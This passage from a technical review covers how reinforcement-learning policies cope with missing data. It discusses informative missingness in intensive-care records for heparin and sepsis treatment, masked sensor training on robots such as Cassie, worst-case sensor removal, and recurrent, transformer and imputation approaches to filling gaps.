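Suppose a patient's blood takes 60 seconds to clot in a test at 8 a.m. and 85 seconds in the next test at 8 p.m. If gaps are filled with the last measurement, the record shows 60 at 8 a.m., noon and 4 p.m., then 85 at 8 p.m. If the doctor changed the dose of an anticoagulant at noon, the record shows no effect by 4 p.m. The whole change appears between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., so training may attribute it to the dose given at 4 p.m. Over many patients, a policy can learn that clotting time stays constant between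 tests whatever the dose.

A policy may learn that a missing test indicates a stable patient. This is partly true, which makes the error harder to notice. Fleming and colleagues studied 8,983 intensive-care patients who received heparin, an anticoagulant that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and fail to prevent clots if it is too low. They measured how much aPTT, a clotting time, changed between the tests before and after a given moment. The median change was 27 seconds when doctors had not ordered prothrombin time, another clotting test, at that moment, and 35 seconds when they had. The researchers found a significant difference in the same direction for five other tests.

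Fleming and colleagues then trained dosing policies on the filled records, with and without a flag for each value that had been missing. They estimated the policies' returns by giving more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's choices. The policies trained with flags had higher estimated returns in all four versions of this calculation, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

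The estimates are also doubtful. For the same policy without flags, they ranged from −0.5 to −3.8, a much larger gap than any difference the flags made. Every observation subtracted at least one point from a patient's return, so no return could be higher than −1, and an average of −0.5 is impossible. The clotting data are therefore better evidence for informative missingness than the estimated benefit to treatment is.

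### Later work on sepsis treatment

A flag shows that a value is old but not how old. *Exploring Optimal Control With Observations at a Cost* (2020) extended the idea with counters that track the age of each value carried forward. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, go further and reduce the influence of old values:

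filled value = ξ × last value + (1 − ξ) × average value

The weight ξ shrinks towards zero as the last measurement ages, at a rate the network learns. With a last value of 85, an average of 60 and a ξ of 0.5, the filled value is 72.5. The average comes from recorded values, which may overrepresent sicker patients, as in the lactate example. The network also receives the age of each value and how often measurements are taken, which could help it correct for this bias.

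Liang and colleagues applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using three databases of intensive-care records. The policy chose among nine treatment options every four hours for up to 72 hours. Survival earned 1 and death in hospital −1. The table gives estimated returns:

| Database | Stays | Doctors' decisions | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 15,415 | 0.528 | 0.679 |
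| MIMIC-IV | 32,837 | 0.521 | 0.634 |
| eICU | 24,562 | 0.534 | 0.604 |

Part of the advantage came from written notes. Without them, the estimate for MIMIC-III was 0.574, and the gain was smallest in eICU, where the policy had no notes. In MIMIC-III, the estimated gain was largest for the sickest patients, from 0.192 to 0.344. Doctors measure these patients most often, so the pattern of measurements may be especially informative.

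No patient received this policy's treatment. The estimates come from *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns a Q-function from recorded treatments and uses it to predict the policy's return. If a doctor gave less treatment because a patient looked better than the record suggests, the method may attribute the patient's survival to the lighter treatment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded bedside assessments could affect the results.

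In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested estimates of policy performance against outcomes in the UVA/Padova simulator. They trained insulin policies on records with the original decision times and on copies averaged over two or four hours. The averaged copies produced worse policies, and the four-hour copies produced the worst. Yet fitted Q-evaluation predicted 1.5- to 3-fold improvements for policies that did no better in the simulator than the controller that had generated the data.

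Averaging changed the history that both the policy and its evaluation learned from. In one example, an increase in insulin that followed a meal appeared to come before it. Frost and colleagues used continuous doses and only a few measurements, so their results do not show how far off the sepsis estimates are. But those estimates also rely on four-hour decision steps and fitted Q-evaluation, so they are weak evidence that the policy would save lives.

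### When measurement habits change

For a robot, a flag that marks a camera as dead means the same in any building. The meaning of a missing blood test depends on who orders tests and why. Suppose 20 percent of patients are unstable, and doctors test 90 percent of the unstable patients and 30 percent of the stable ones. The table shows what a test, or its absence, then implies:

| Testing practice | Tested patients who are unstable | Untested patients who are unstable |
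|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose whom to test | 43 percent | 3 percent |
| The hospital tests everyone | 20 percent | No one is untested |
| The analyser breaks and nobody gets a test | No one is tested | 20 percent |

Where doctors mainly test patients who worry them, a policy trained on their records can safely treat a missing test as reassuring. If the analyser breaks, the risk associated with a missing result is about six times as high. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the policy may treat too many patients as unstable. Flags and counters that track missing measurements make the link between testing and risk easier to learn, so they can improve results in one hospital and worsen them in another. A policy could also make its own training data out of date if doctors ordered fewer tests because they trusted its advice.

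Frost and colleagues found that policies trained for frequent adjustments did worse when real decisions came at irregular intervals. Suppose a policy sets an insulin infusion at 3 units an hour on the assumption that the rate will be revised after ten minutes, when the patient has received half a unit. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient receives 6 units, even though every measurement was correct when the policy used it.

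## Training policies with sensors removed

Masked training switches sensors off at random while a policy is learning, to teach it to cope with gaps in its data. Engineers have to create these gaps because robots usually train in simulators with perfect sensors, whereas hospital records already contain gaps.

### One episode of masked training

A typical episode runs as follows:

1. The software randomly selects which sensors are missing.
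2. It replaces their readings with a substitute, usually zero, or leaves those inputs out altogether.
3. It adds an availability mask that shows which sensors are working.
4. The policy chooses actions from this reduced observation, while the simulator calculates rewards from the true state.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, and the next episode starts with a new selection.

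Because the reward depends on the true state, a robot that misjudges a hidden joint angle still falls and loses reward. Over many episodes, training raises the average

J(π) = Σ p(m) · G(π, m)

Here m is a set of missing sensors, p(m) is the probability of selecting it, and G(π, m) is the expected return of policy π when those sensors are missing. A set that is rarely selected has little effect on the average, even if the policy performs very badly without those sensors.

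The availability mask in step 3 can make a large difference. Suppose two sensors both measure the distance to a wall exactly, and a simple policy estimates the distance by multiplying each reading by a weight w and adding the results. With w = 0.5 the estimate is correct, but it halves if one sensor fails and reads zero. Suppose training covers three cases equally often: both sensors work, only the first works, or only the second works. The weight with the smallest average squared error is then 2/3, which makes the estimate a third too low when one sensor is missing and a third too high when both work. With the mask, a network can learn to use a weight of 0.5 when both sensors work and 1 when only one does, which makes the estimate correct in all three cases.

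The plasma policy of Sorokin and colleagues received no mask, so it had to recognise missing sensors by their average readings.

The kind of fault a policy learns to handle depends on when the sensors to remove are chosen. Sorokin and colleagues keep the same sensors missing for a whole episode, which matches the case where engineers find a dead sensor before an experiment starts. The policy is never trained on sensors that fail partway through an episode, which the team leaves to future work.

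### Two versions from 2017

Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive round a racetrack without obstacles or other cars. Its three inputs were a list of ten numbers (such as speed and position relative to the centre of the track), a laser scanner and a front camera. Whenever the software masked some of these inputs, it scaled up the rest, which is another way to solve the problem of the two distance sensors.

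In the best-known test from this work, the researchers added random errors to the sensor readings. The score of the policy trained with masking fell by 9.8 percent, while that of a comparison system fell by 51.7 percent. The comparison system consisted of three policies, each with one source of data, and a controller that chose between them, so the two systems differed in more than masking. Both systems had all their sensors during the test.

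A separate test blocked whole sources of data and told the policy which ones. A policy trained without masking did badly when it lost the camera, which supplied 88 percent of the features that the network combined. Ordinary dropout inside the network helped somewhat, and training with masking helped more. The policy trained with masking could drive even with the camera and laser blocked. The ten remaining input values contain most of what a driver needs on an empty track, so this result would not carry over to a road with other cars.

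A policy trained with masking may still act differently depending on which sensors are available, so the car might jerk when one fails. Liu and colleagues penalized the policy for choosing different actions with different sets of sensors. With one of their two learning algorithms, masking alone reduced the variance of steering commands across these sets from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.014. With the other, masking alone reduced the variance from 0.333 to 0.030, and adding the penalty reduced it very little further.

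Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had more trouble with masking. Their wheeled robot had to find and pick up a drinks can in a small arena. It carried one lidar and received data from two more in the corners over Wi-Fi. Masking the remote lidars from the start of training did not work well, so the team trained in two stages. They first trained a Q-network, which estimates the Q-value of each action, with all three lidars. They then trained a copy to give the same Q-values while each remote lidar was missing half the time, a technique called *DropPath*. The second stage minimised

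[Q_full(s, a) − Q_masked(s, a)]²

where only the first network receives every reading.

In 100 simulated runs without the remote lidars, the original network did worse than random movement. The copy did about as well as a policy trained with only the robot's own lidar. When all three lidars worked, the copy did almost as well as the original network.

The second stage has a weakness that the experiment did not test. The squared error is smallest when the copy outputs the average full-sensor Q-values across all situations that fit its remaining readings. Like the QMDP method behind ACAS Xu, the copy may therefore undervalue actions that prepare for a long outage, such as turning round to look for the can.

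### Omitting cameras and flagging joint sensors

In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) applied masked training to more sensors and harder tasks, and redesigned the part of the network that combines the inputs.

In this design, a small network converts each camera image into a list of 512 numbers. A transformer then combines the lists, treating them as an unordered set, so the software can leave out a failed camera's list without replacing it. The transformer also has one extra input, which is always present and gathers information from the others. The policy receives only the output for this extra input, so it always gets a list of the same length.

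Joint sensors needed different treatment because training became very unstable when the team gave each one its own place in the transformer. On a simulated walking robot, only one of five training runs succeeded with the largest transformer, and none succeeded with two smaller ones. The team therefore put all the joint readings into one list, added a one or zero for each sensor to show whether it was working, and passed the list through a single small network.

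With M sensors, the software first picks a random group of between 1 and M − 1, then removes each member with probability p, so at least one sensor always remains. If all group sizes are equally likely and p is 0.5, a policy with four sensors has all of them working about 29 percent of the time. Removing each sensor independently instead makes a complete set very unlikely when there are many sensors. With 114 magnetic sensors and a 30 percent chance of losing each, the chance that all of them work in a given episode is about two in a billion billion, so the plasma policy almost certainly never trained with a complete set.

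Skand and colleagues first tested the loss of single sensors on Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that has to walk or run, forwards or backwards. With every sensor working, ordinary policies earned returns of 900 to 950. The team then replaced the readings from one of seven sensors with zeros. Losing a foot sensor could be almost harmless, but the most damaging loss left returns 5 to 20 times lower than the least damaging. With masked training, average returns stayed high on all four tasks. Training with zeros but no flags also helped, but much less than the full method, which suggests that the flags are important.

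The team also trained simulated arms and mobile robots with four images, a colour and a depth image from each of two viewpoints. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Task | Ordinary policy, all images | New network without masked training, one image missing | New network with masked training, one image missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| Pick up household objects | 83 | 18 | 79 |
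| Stack cubes | 96 | 15 | 82 |
| Open a drawer | 81 | 19 | 79 |
| Open a door | 76 | 28 | 77 |

A network that can accept a missing image is evidently of little use unless it has trained with images missing. The network's design also matters. On three of the tasks, masked training gave success rates 93 percent higher on average with the transformer than with a simpler network.

In a harder test, the robots had only one of the four images plus proprioception, and they kept about 70 to 80 percent of their normal performance on average. They did better with an image from the fixed viewpoint than with one from the robot's own. In the vision-language-action models that Suh and colleagues tested, the wrist camera usually mattered more, so no general rule seems to determine which camera most needs a backup.

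Training took longer with the new method, but how much longer varied widely by task. On a single graphics processor, the time rose from 1 to 3.1 hours for Walker, from 13 to 20 hours for picking up a cube and from 25 to 32 hours for stacking cubes. The average increase was 72 percent, or 27 percent without Walker. The network for these tasks grew from 5 million to 7.2 million parameters.

### A two-legged robot without its shin sensors

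Cassie is a two-legged robot with no arms or cameras. Skand and colleagues trained it to walk in simulation for a billion steps, half of them with random pushes. Training took 70 hours, and masking added almost no time. They then ran the policy on the physical robot and disabled up to four joint encoders, one on each shin and one on each tarsus, the segment below the shin. An ordinary policy received zeros in place of the missing readings.

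The researchers timed how long Cassie took to walk 8 feet (2.4 metres) and to turn a full circle on the spot. At the commanded speeds, these should take about 9.7 and 24 seconds. The table gives the average of two trials in seconds:

| Failed encoders | Walking, ordinary | Walking, masked | Turning, ordinary | Turning, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.3 | Fell | 25.2 |
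| Right shin | Fell | 9.2 | Fell | 25.4 |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 | 8.1 | 32.5 | 26.9 |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.7 | Fell | 25.4 |
| All four | Fell | 7.7 | Fell | 25.4 |

Two trials are too few to compare the times closely, and a shorter time isn't necessarily better, since Cassie walked about a quarter faster than commanded with all four encoders missing. The falls are much stronger evidence. If each entry marked "fell" also represents two trials, the ordinary policy fell in all 16 trials with a failed shin encoder, and the masked policy fell in none. However, these results come from a single policy of each kind, and another training run might have gone differently.

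The choice of encoders also made the test easier. Skand and colleagues removed only encoders on joints that no motor drives directly, and the robot's low-level controller needs none of them. The policy still received readings from the motor-driven joints, which probably provide a good deal of information about the position of the shins. Cassie's policy also has a memory of earlier steps, which may have helped it reconstruct the missing angles. A broken encoder on a motor-driven joint would be a harder test, because it would also cause the kind of controller error that did the most harm in Cui and colleagues' robot-arm experiments.

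### When the mask is wrong or the other sensors are not enough

Skand and colleagues name two limits of their method. The first is that the robot's software must already have identified which sensors have failed. If a camera image is white with glare and the software still marks the camera as working, the network processes the image as if it were a normal view.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested masked training in the driving simulator CARLA without telling the policy about sensor faults. They corrupted up to five of the car's sensors with noise, glare, flickering brightness or delayed images. A policy with masked training based on the method of Skand and colleagues was more consistent than an ordinary one, but glare and delay still noticeably reduced its score.

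Zollicoffer and colleagues got better results by adding a check to masked training. A learned model predicts what should happen next, and the software ignores sensors whose readings don't fit the prediction well. Delayed images also lowered this version's scores, and the tests always left at least one sensor clean. Blackout training was similarly limited in the tests on vision-language-action models, where training with black images from either camera helped little when a camera froze.

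The second limit is that the remaining sensors must provide enough information to choose a good action. If the mass on a line starts without a position reading, the policy cannot determine where the target is, however long it trains. It can learn at most a cautious compromise from such episodes, and Skand and colleagues warn that such episodes can make learning harder. This may partly explain why masking from the start failed for Bohez and colleagues, whose robot could not see a can behind it once the remote lidars were off.

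Engineers can exclude from training any combination of missing sensors that a policy could not cope with, but the robot still needs some response if one occurs in use. Cutting the power does not work for Cassie, because the robot falls over.

### The sensor that random removal neglects

Removing sensors at random gives a policy equal practice without each one, although sensors are rarely equally important. *Admissable* (2026) studies this problem on Hopper, Walker and the four-legged Ant, three simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmarks whose observations contain 11, 17 and 105 readings. If each training episode for Ant removes one reading at random, the most important one is missing in fewer than 1 percent of episodes. If a policy earns a reward of 3,000 when any one of the other 104 readings is missing and nothing when this one is, its average over all 105 cases is still 2,971. Fixing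 this weakness would therefore barely raise the average reward that training maximizes.

The paper therefore trains policies directly for its worst-case measure of robustness, using a *max-min objective*:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over missing sets u of V_u(s₀)

V_u(s₀) is the expected return from the starting state when the readings in u are missing for the whole episode. The formula models an opponent who inspects the finished policy and removes the readings whose loss lowers its expected return most. The paper calls this *adversarial missingness*. This opponent can delete readings completely, up to a fixed number (one in the experiments), whereas the opponent of Zhang and colleagues can only shift readings slightly.

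Training approximates the opponent with a changing set of probabilities. At first, each reading is equally likely to be missing. Every 5,000 steps, the software tests the policy with each reading removed in turn and records the average return, a_u. It then sets the probability of removing each reading in proportion to

1 / (a_u − l + ε)

where l is a lower bound on the return, set to zero here, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Missing readings become zeros, and an availability mask marks them.

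With four readings and returns of 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 500, the probabilities of removal are 11, 11, 11 and 67 percent. The first three readings are still removed sometimes because always removing the one with the lowest return could make training unstable and cause the policy to lose its ability to work without the others.

On all three robots, policies trained this way had higher worst-case returns, averaged over five runs, than policies trained with random removal. The advantage grew with the number of readings and was largest for Ant, where training with random removal left the catastrophic weakness in place.

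The max-min objective can fail when the robot cannot do without a particular reading. If every policy earns zero when that reading is missing, the minimum is zero for all of them, and the objective cannot rank them. The sampling rule also concentrates training on that reading. Suppose 104 readings have returns of 3,000 and one has a return of 1. The rule then removes that one reading in about 97 percent of episodes, so nearly all the practice goes into a task that may be impossible. A designer would have to find such readings first and protect them in some other way, such as with a second sensor.

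The method also requires a lot of testing. If a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, the usual limit for these robots, testing every reading on Ant once can take 105,000 steps, compared with 5,000 steps of training between tests. Allowing two missing readings would add 5,460 pairs to test. The paper leaves multiple missing readings to future work, so its results do not cover a cable fault that disables several sensors at once. It suggests looking for more efficient ways to estimate the returns.

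### What masked training costs when every sensor works

*Admissable* reports only worst-case returns, so it does not show how well its policies perform with all their sensors. They may perform worse than policies trained with every sensor, because every training episode has a missing reading. They may therefore never have practised with the complete set, which they will have most of the time.

Other experiments found only a small or negligible loss of performance. Liu and colleagues found slightly lower final scores after masked training, and the loss from DropPath was negligible. Cassie's turning time hardly changed, and blackout training had little effect on the success of Suh and colleagues' simulated robot arm.

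Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, found a more consistent drawback in networks that estimate a quantity, such as heart rate or tyre temperature, but do not choose actions. They tested three ways of making one type of network more robust, including masked training, on data from six fields. All three made the estimates less accurate when every sensor worked.

Randomly removing sensors during training can also make a policy much worse, even when all its sensors work. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* tested three training methods on a two-armed robot that learned by imitation from camera images, written instructions and motor currents. With everything working, the robot completed 14 of 30 trials after ordinary training and 4 of 30 after training with random removal.

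The third method resembles adversarial missingness but needs no separate test runs, because it removes whichever type of input the network currently gives the most weight. It also rewards the network for spreading its weight evenly, and it stops removing inputs towards the end of training so that the policy finishes with all of them. After this training, the robot completed 15 of 30 trials with everything working. It again completed 15 when the researchers blanked all the cameras at a random 10 percent of planning steps, compared with 2 after ordinary training.

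Although the totals are equal, targeted removal may have made the robot less precise. With working cameras, the robot closed a zipper in three of five trials after ordinary training but in none after targeted removal, because it could not grasp the tab. With only five trials per task, this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between targeted and random removal may partly come from the extra reward for even weighting, rather than entirely from the choice of which input to remove.

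Removing too many sensors during training can cause failures that don't show up in the average error. When Sorokin and colleagues removed 50 percent of the plasma sensors in training instead of 30 percent, the average shape error fell from 4.1 to 3.9 centimetres, but the policy lost the intended plasma configuration for some target shapes. The error at the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, had a standard deviation of 15.4 centimetres across the shapes, compared with 1.6 at the lower rate. Policies trained with at least half the sensors removed did better with some sensors missing than with all 114, probably because the full set was so different from the inputs they were trained on.

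The team chose the 30 percent version, which was close to the 29 percent of sensors not working on the real machine. That version then controlled the plasma in two physical experiments, with average shape errors of 2.6 to 3.4 centimetres.

How much normal performance is worth giving up depends on how often sensors fail and how much harm a failure does. Suppose an ordinary policy earns a return of 3,000 with all its sensors and 500 without the most important one, while a policy trained for the worst case earns 2,700 with all its sensors and 2,000 without that one. The second policy has the higher average return only if the sensor is missing in more than one run in six, and few real sensors are that unreliable. The main reason to train for the worst case is therefore to avoid harm that the return doesn't measure, such as a broken robot or an injured bystander.

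## Filling the gap from memory or prediction

Masked training teaches a policy to work with the remaining sensors, but a policy can sometimes do better by estimating what the failed sensor would have measured. It can use earlier readings, other sensors or a model of how the robot moves, but only while these still determine the missing value. For example, a robot that loses its camera in front of a closed door can rely on its last image as long as the door stays closed.

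### How an estimate goes out of date

Suppose a walking robot's knee swings around an average angle of 1.2 radians, by 0.4 radians each way, one and a half times a second. Its encoder fails as the knee passes the middle of the swing at 3.77 radians per second. The simplest estimate assumes that the velocity stays the same:

estimated angle = last angle + last velocity × time since the fault

The table compares this estimate with simply assuming the average angle. All angles are in radians:

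| Time since the fault | True angle | Error when extrapolating | Error when assuming the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 1.27 | Under 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.80 | 2.29 | 0.40 |

Extrapolation is almost perfect for one control step, but after a fifth of a second it is hardly better than using the average, and after half a second far worse. A good estimator should therefore shift from the last reading towards the average as the gap lengthens, as Liang and colleagues' method does for hospital measurements.

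A better model of the motion stays useful for longer. If the software models the knee's motion as a regular swing but sets the rhythm 5 percent too fast, its error after half a second is at most 0.09 radians. After about seven seconds, however, the estimate is half a cycle ahead, so it shows the knee bending while the real knee straightens.

Occasional real readings stop such errors from building up. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) simulated a wheeled robot following a figure-of-eight path. Its wheel sensors and gyroscope had small errors, and it sometimes measured the distance and direction to known landmarks. When the software ignored the landmarks, the robot typically strayed 1.05 metres from the path. With a Kalman filter, which weighs a motion model against each new measurement, it strayed 0.21 metres. A small recurrent network that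 corrected the filter's estimate reduced this to 0.16 metres.

Raghavan and Singh also trained some networks with landmark outages of 3.2 to 5.8 seconds, in addition to the usual ones of 0.6 to 2.7 seconds. In a test that combined several sensor problems, this reduced one network's tracking error from 1.72 to 1.06 metres. The added training brought no consistent gain when outages were the only problem, so training on longer gaps does not reliably make a policy better at bridging them.

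### How a network stores the past

The simplest form of memory is a window, which feeds the network the last few observations together. At 50 observations a second, a window of ten covers a fifth of a second. Once an outage lasts longer than that, the window contains no readings from the failed sensor.

A *recurrent network* instead keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it with each observation o:

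h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

Training determines the function f. Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, use gates to control how much of the old state to keep. A *state-space model* uses a simpler, often linear, update. In the most basic case, each number in the state follows h_t = a · h_{t−1} + b · o_t. If a is 0.98, half of the old value remains after 34 steps, or about 0.7 seconds.

A *transformer* keeps the recent observations themselves and calculates how much weight to give each one for the current decision. It can skip the gaps and use the last good reading if that reading is still in its window.

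*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) added an LSTM to a Q-network that played Atari games. The original network received four frames at a time. The recurrent network received one, so it had to combine information over time to estimate, for example, how fast the ball was moving in Pong. Hausknecht and Stone then hid each Pong frame with a probability of one half. The recurrent network still played well, as did a network without recurrence that received ten frames at once.

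They also trained networks on nine normal games and hid frames only after training. Both the recurrent network and the original one lost much of their score, but the recurrent one kept more at every rate of flicker. The gaps were short. When each frame has an independent 50% chance of disappearing, a gap lasts two frames on average, and the chance that any given ten frames in a row are all missing is about one in a thousand.

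### A puck that disappears

Air hockey is a good test of longer gaps because the hidden object moves fast but predictably. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) simulated a robot arm that defends a goal against a single shot. The arm's policy receives the puck's position for a tenth of a second, then zeros for up to half a second, with a flag that shows the puck is hidden. Many shots come in pairs that reach almost the same point when tracking stops but then head for opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory has to start responding to both shots in the same way.

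Fan and Obst trained a teacher with memory by reinforcement learning, then trained smaller networks to imitate it. The table gives the percentage of shots that each type saved:

| Policy | Puck hidden for 0.4 seconds | Puck hidden for 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44 | 42 |
| Window of ten observations | 86 | 86 |
| Recurrent networks | 98 to 99 | 94 to 96 |
| Teacher | 98 | 96 |

To check that the teacher used its memory, the researchers erased its hidden state at the moment tracking stopped. At 0.4 seconds, the teacher's save rate fell from 96 to 50 percent. The window did surprisingly well for a memory that covers only 0.2 seconds, possibly because the arm had already started to move the right way, so its position showed where the puck was going.

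A recurrent network with a purely linear update did as well as a GRU whose memory had eight times as many parameters. Fan and Obst suggest this is because a hidden puck slides at nearly constant velocity until it bounces off a wall. They expect a linear memory to be insufficient when the hidden object can change its behaviour, for example when an opponent hits the puck.

Even here, performance began to fall as the gap grew. On the 45 shots that were not part of a pair, the linear network and the GRU each saved 92 percent with a 0.4-second gap. With a 0.5-second gap, the linear network saved 71 percent, the GRU 74 percent, and the teacher 82 percent.

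### Flickering sensors on simulated robots

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared more types of memory on four MuJoCo robots with flickering sensors. They used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm to train each type of network from eight random starting points, for a million steps each, and tested every resulting policy over 100 episodes.

A standard transformer had the highest median return on all four robots. The recurrent and state-space networks sometimes beat the memoryless network by a small margin, but more often they did no better and had more episodes with very low returns. A transformer variant with a recurrent memory had the same problem. Another variant, UniTS, which processes each sensor's history separately before combining them, did poorly throughout. Ant, which has by far the most readings, remained difficult, and memory gave most of the networks little benefit there.

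Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that missing readings disrupt a recurrent network's hidden state because the network relies on a regular stream of inputs, whereas a transformer can attend directly to whichever past readings exist. This is plausible for the faults they tested, but those lasted only 1.1 steps on average, so the task was mostly to find the previous observation, which suits a transformer well.

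The ranking could change with longer outages. If the same share of readings were missing but outages lasted 111 steps on average, the last real reading would be more than 16 steps old in about 87 percent of outage steps. A policy that looked back 16 steps, the length of the training segments in these experiments, would then usually find no real reading.

Other results also give reason not to dismiss recurrent networks in general. They almost matched the teacher in air hockey. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that two recurrent policies clearly outperformed memoryless ones when observations of simulated patients were noisy and incomplete, although the difference was small with complete information. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used shared training settings, which may have suited the transformer better.

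### MEMBOT's uneven results

*MEMBOT* separates memory from decision-making. One network compresses each observation, a second combines the compressed observation with past ones to estimate the current situation, and a third chooses the action. The memory is either an LSTM or a small state-space model.

Training has two phases. In the first, the memory learns from expert demonstrations of several tasks. It has to support both predicting the expert's action and reconstructing the observation, which encourages it to retain information about the scene. In the second, reinforcement learning adapts the whole system to one task, with some further imitation of the experts.

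The tests replaced whole observations with zeros at random. The table gives success rates in percent for the state-space version and for a policy without memory:

| Task | Memory, all observations | Memory, 80 percent | Memory, 50 percent | No memory, all observations | No memory, 80 percent | No memory, 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95 | 45 | 9 | 46 | 24 | 1 |
| Press a handle | 82 | 62 | 7 | 39 | 20 | 1 |
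| Close a drawer | 54 | 58 | 62 | 64 | 55 | 37 |

The paper's main claim is that MEMBOT keeps up to 80 percent of its best performance when half the observations are missing. Only the results on the drawer-closing task support this. On the other two tasks, the state-space version kept about 9 percent.

Memory also helped when no observations were missing, so a higher success rate alone does not show that the policy used memory to make up for missing observations. On plate sliding, losing one observation in five roughly halved the success rate with or without memory. On handle pressing, the policy with memory kept about three-quarters of its success rate and the one without kept about half, which is better evidence for memory.

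The LSTM version did almost as well when it trained with only the latest ten observations, and dropping the reconstruction task made little difference. The losses were large even though the gaps were short, averaging two steps when half the observations were missing. A longer memory would probably not have prevented them.

### Remembering the ground

Memory has worked well for terrain because the ground usually stays where it was. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Software combines depth camera or lidar data into a map, and the policy receives the height of the ground at points around each foot. Snow, reflective floors and tall grass can make this map wrong or leave it empty.

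The policy contains a recurrent network that combines the map with proprioception to form a belief about the terrain. A learned gate limits how much of the map gets through:

belief = estimate from memory and current inputs + α × features of the terrain map

The network calculates a separate α for each feature from its current estimate. When α is near zero, that feature of the map has almost no direct effect.

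As with the Go2, a student policy learned to imitate a teacher that knew the exact terrain. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from bad readings. The map had ordinary errors in 60 percent of training episodes, large offsets in 30 percent, and too much noise to be useful in 10 percent.

To test complete sensor failure, Miki and colleagues covered the sensors and sent the robot up and down two steps. The robot could not detect the first step until its foot hit it. The network then raised its estimate of the terrain height, and the robot climbed the steps. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance and lowered its hind legs gently. Covering the sensors fed the policy random noise, a fault it had been trained on. A frozen map would be a different test because it would still look like real ground.

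The network made a similar correction when sensor readings were misleading. The sensors registered a foam block as solid, and the robot tried to step on it. After the foot sank in, the network lowered its height estimate and kept the new value even after the foot had left the ground. Ground contact provides a second measurement of the terrain, but only after the robot has taken the step. Miki and colleagues warn that the policy acts as if the ground is continuous where the map is incomplete, so the robot might walk off a cliff edge that the sensors cannot detect.

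Walking robots need this kind of memory even when every sensor works, because a forward-facing camera cannot see the ground under the hind legs. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a GRU combines depth images from one such camera with the robot's orientation and foot positions to produce a height map that includes terrain the robot has already passed over.

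### When a policy ignores or loses its memory

A policy that has a memory may not use it. In imitation learning, the current image is often enough to predict the expert's action, so the network may learn little from the past. *SmoLSTM* (2026) describes a robot policy whose training counters this by removing the whole observation at 15 percent of steps. At those steps, only the memory can inform the next action.

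A policy that relies on its memory can fail when that memory is lost. *DRAM* (2026) added a recurrent memory to π0.5, which raised its success on the long LIBERO-10 tasks from 96 to 99 percent. Resetting the memory every 8, 32 or 128 frames reduced success to between 73 and 76 percent, well below that of the original model without memory. A software restart mid-task could therefore do more harm to a policy with memory than to one without.

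Changes in timing can also cause trouble, because a recurrent network usually updates once per observation. If a camera slows from ten images a second to five, each update covers twice as much time. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trained policies by imitation with an image every tenth of a second and tested them at other intervals. A memory designed around the measured time between images had an average success rate of 77.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for the best alternative that also received this measurement.

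### Predicting the missing reading

*Imputation* estimates the missing reading and passes it to the policy as if it came from the sensor, whereas memory inside a policy affects its actions without producing an explicit estimate. The simplest method repeats the last value, and the most elaborate uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the sensor readings that will follow a given action. An existing policy can use imputed readings without retraining, and engineers can compare the predictions with what really happened.

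In a long gap, however, each prediction starts from the one before, so errors can compound. If e is the error, d is the new error that each step adds and g is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks, then

e_{t+1} = g · e_t + d

With d = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. With g = 1.05, it reaches 0.33 after 20 steps and 3.5 after 60. A swinging pendulum with friction resembles the first case, and a pole balanced on its end resembles the second. The policy can increase the error further by acting on a wrong prediction and moving the robot into a situation that the model predicts less well.

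A model's accuracy over a long gap may also be a poor guide to its usefulness in normal operation. Raghavan and Singh ranked six estimators by their error after two seconds without landmarks. In 18 of 24 sensing conditions, the top-ranked estimator was not the one that kept the robot closest to its path. When they ranked the estimators on recordings that included the usual landmark readings, this mismatch occurred in only five conditions. Predictors therefore need to be tested on gaps of the length they will have to fill.

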